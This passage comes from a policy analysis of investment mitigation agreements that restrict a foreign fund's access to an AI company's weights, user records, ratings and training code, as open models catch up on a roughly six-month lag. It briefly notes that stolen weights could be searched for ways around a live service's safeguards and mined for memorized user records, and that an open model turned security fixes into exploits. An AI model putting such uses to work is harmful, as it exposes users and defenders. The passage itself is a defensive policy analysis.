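A ban on possessing weights doesn't restrict this kind of use, so an agreement has to cover access separately. The developer can close the account of a user who breaks the rules, but a reseller can hide who the real user is, just as it can hide someone distilling the model.

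Uren thinks the controls in Commerce's June letters to Anthropic would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped almost everyone from using the models. They also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that such an off switch would harm American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products, according to National Law Review.

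Remote access is a poor substitute for the model weights if the customer has to work offline, as an army might. But if remote access would meet a buyer's stated need and the buyer still insists on having the weights, officials have reason to ask why.

### A five-year ban when rivals catch up in six months

Suppose the fund signs a five-year ban on the company's weights in February 2027, the month the company releases a new model. In August, someone publishes an open model that is just as good. The ban has 54 months left, but the fund can now get about the same ability free. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. By December, the downloadable DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a combined benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A five-year ban on GPT-4o's weights, signed at its release, would have run until 2029.

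The answer changes if the ban covers every model the company trains, as the model clause does. If the company releases a better model every six months, and an open model matches each one six months later, then over five years the ban protects ten models in turn and keeps the fund about six months behind throughout. A thief who copies one file gets a six-month lead over open models and has to steal again to keep it.

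The ban also protects some things that people can't get from an open model. Someone with the company's weights can search them for ways around the safeguards on its live service, and may be able to extract user records that the model memorized.

Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the full recipe for the training data. Even a full recipe would contain nothing about the company's customers. A diagnosis that a customer received in 2027 will still be sensitive in 2032, so a five-year ban on transferring user records is too short. The ban should last as long as the records exist. Paid ratings lose value sooner, because a rival can hire new raters or use another model as a grader.

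Code falls in between. Suppose a secret method cuts the cost of a training run from $200 million to $100 million, and rivals work it out after a year. A laboratory that stole the method and trained two models in that year would save $200 million, but the theft would save it nothing after that. But an attacker could exploit any security flaws in the code for as long as the company ran it.

| Copy taken in February 2027 | What it gives the fund in August 2027 | What it gives the fund in February 2032 |
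|---|---|---|
| Weights of the newest model | About what a free download would | Almost no useful ability, but possibly some user records |
| User records | Nearly everything they did at first | Much of the same, since medical histories don't expire |
| Paid ratings | Help with training | Probably little |
| Training code | An advantage, while the methods stay secret | Mostly outdated methods, and perhaps flaws in code still in use |

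A drafter could set a different end date for each asset. The agreement could release a model's weights from the strictest controls once an open model performed as well on agreed tests, which would leave monitors more time for the newest files. The tests should include dangerous abilities such as hacking, where open models lag further behind than they do overall.

### Why a leaky limit can still be worth having

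A limit that holds for only six months can still matter. In October, Epoch AI reported that an open Chinese model, GLM 5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If defenders get a model with these abilities six months before attackers do, they can use the time to find and repair flaws. Lambert supports open models but thinks it is much safer if the strongest models stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. He warns that three, six or nine months is a very short time to prepare.

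According to another Just Security article, export controls buy time and impose costs but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. That seems right, but the objection is weaker against a mitigation agreement, which only has to deal with the risk from one transaction.

Open models also make the existing penalties more effective. In the earlier deterrence example, a fund with a 10 percent chance of being punished faced an expected cost of $16 million. Suppose a lead over open models is worth $5 million a month to the fund. If no open model caught up for two years, a stolen copy would be worth $120 million, and the fund would take the risk. If one caught up in six months, a copy stolen on release day would be worth $30 million, still more than the expected cost, but a copy stolen three months later would be worth $15 million, slightly less than the expected cost. The security team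 should therefore concentrate on the first few months after each model is finished, including any time before its release.

An agreement also gives officials someone to hold responsible. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was due to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Acting against the fund would be simpler because it owns $400 million of American shares and, under the model clause, has to report a suspected breach within three days.
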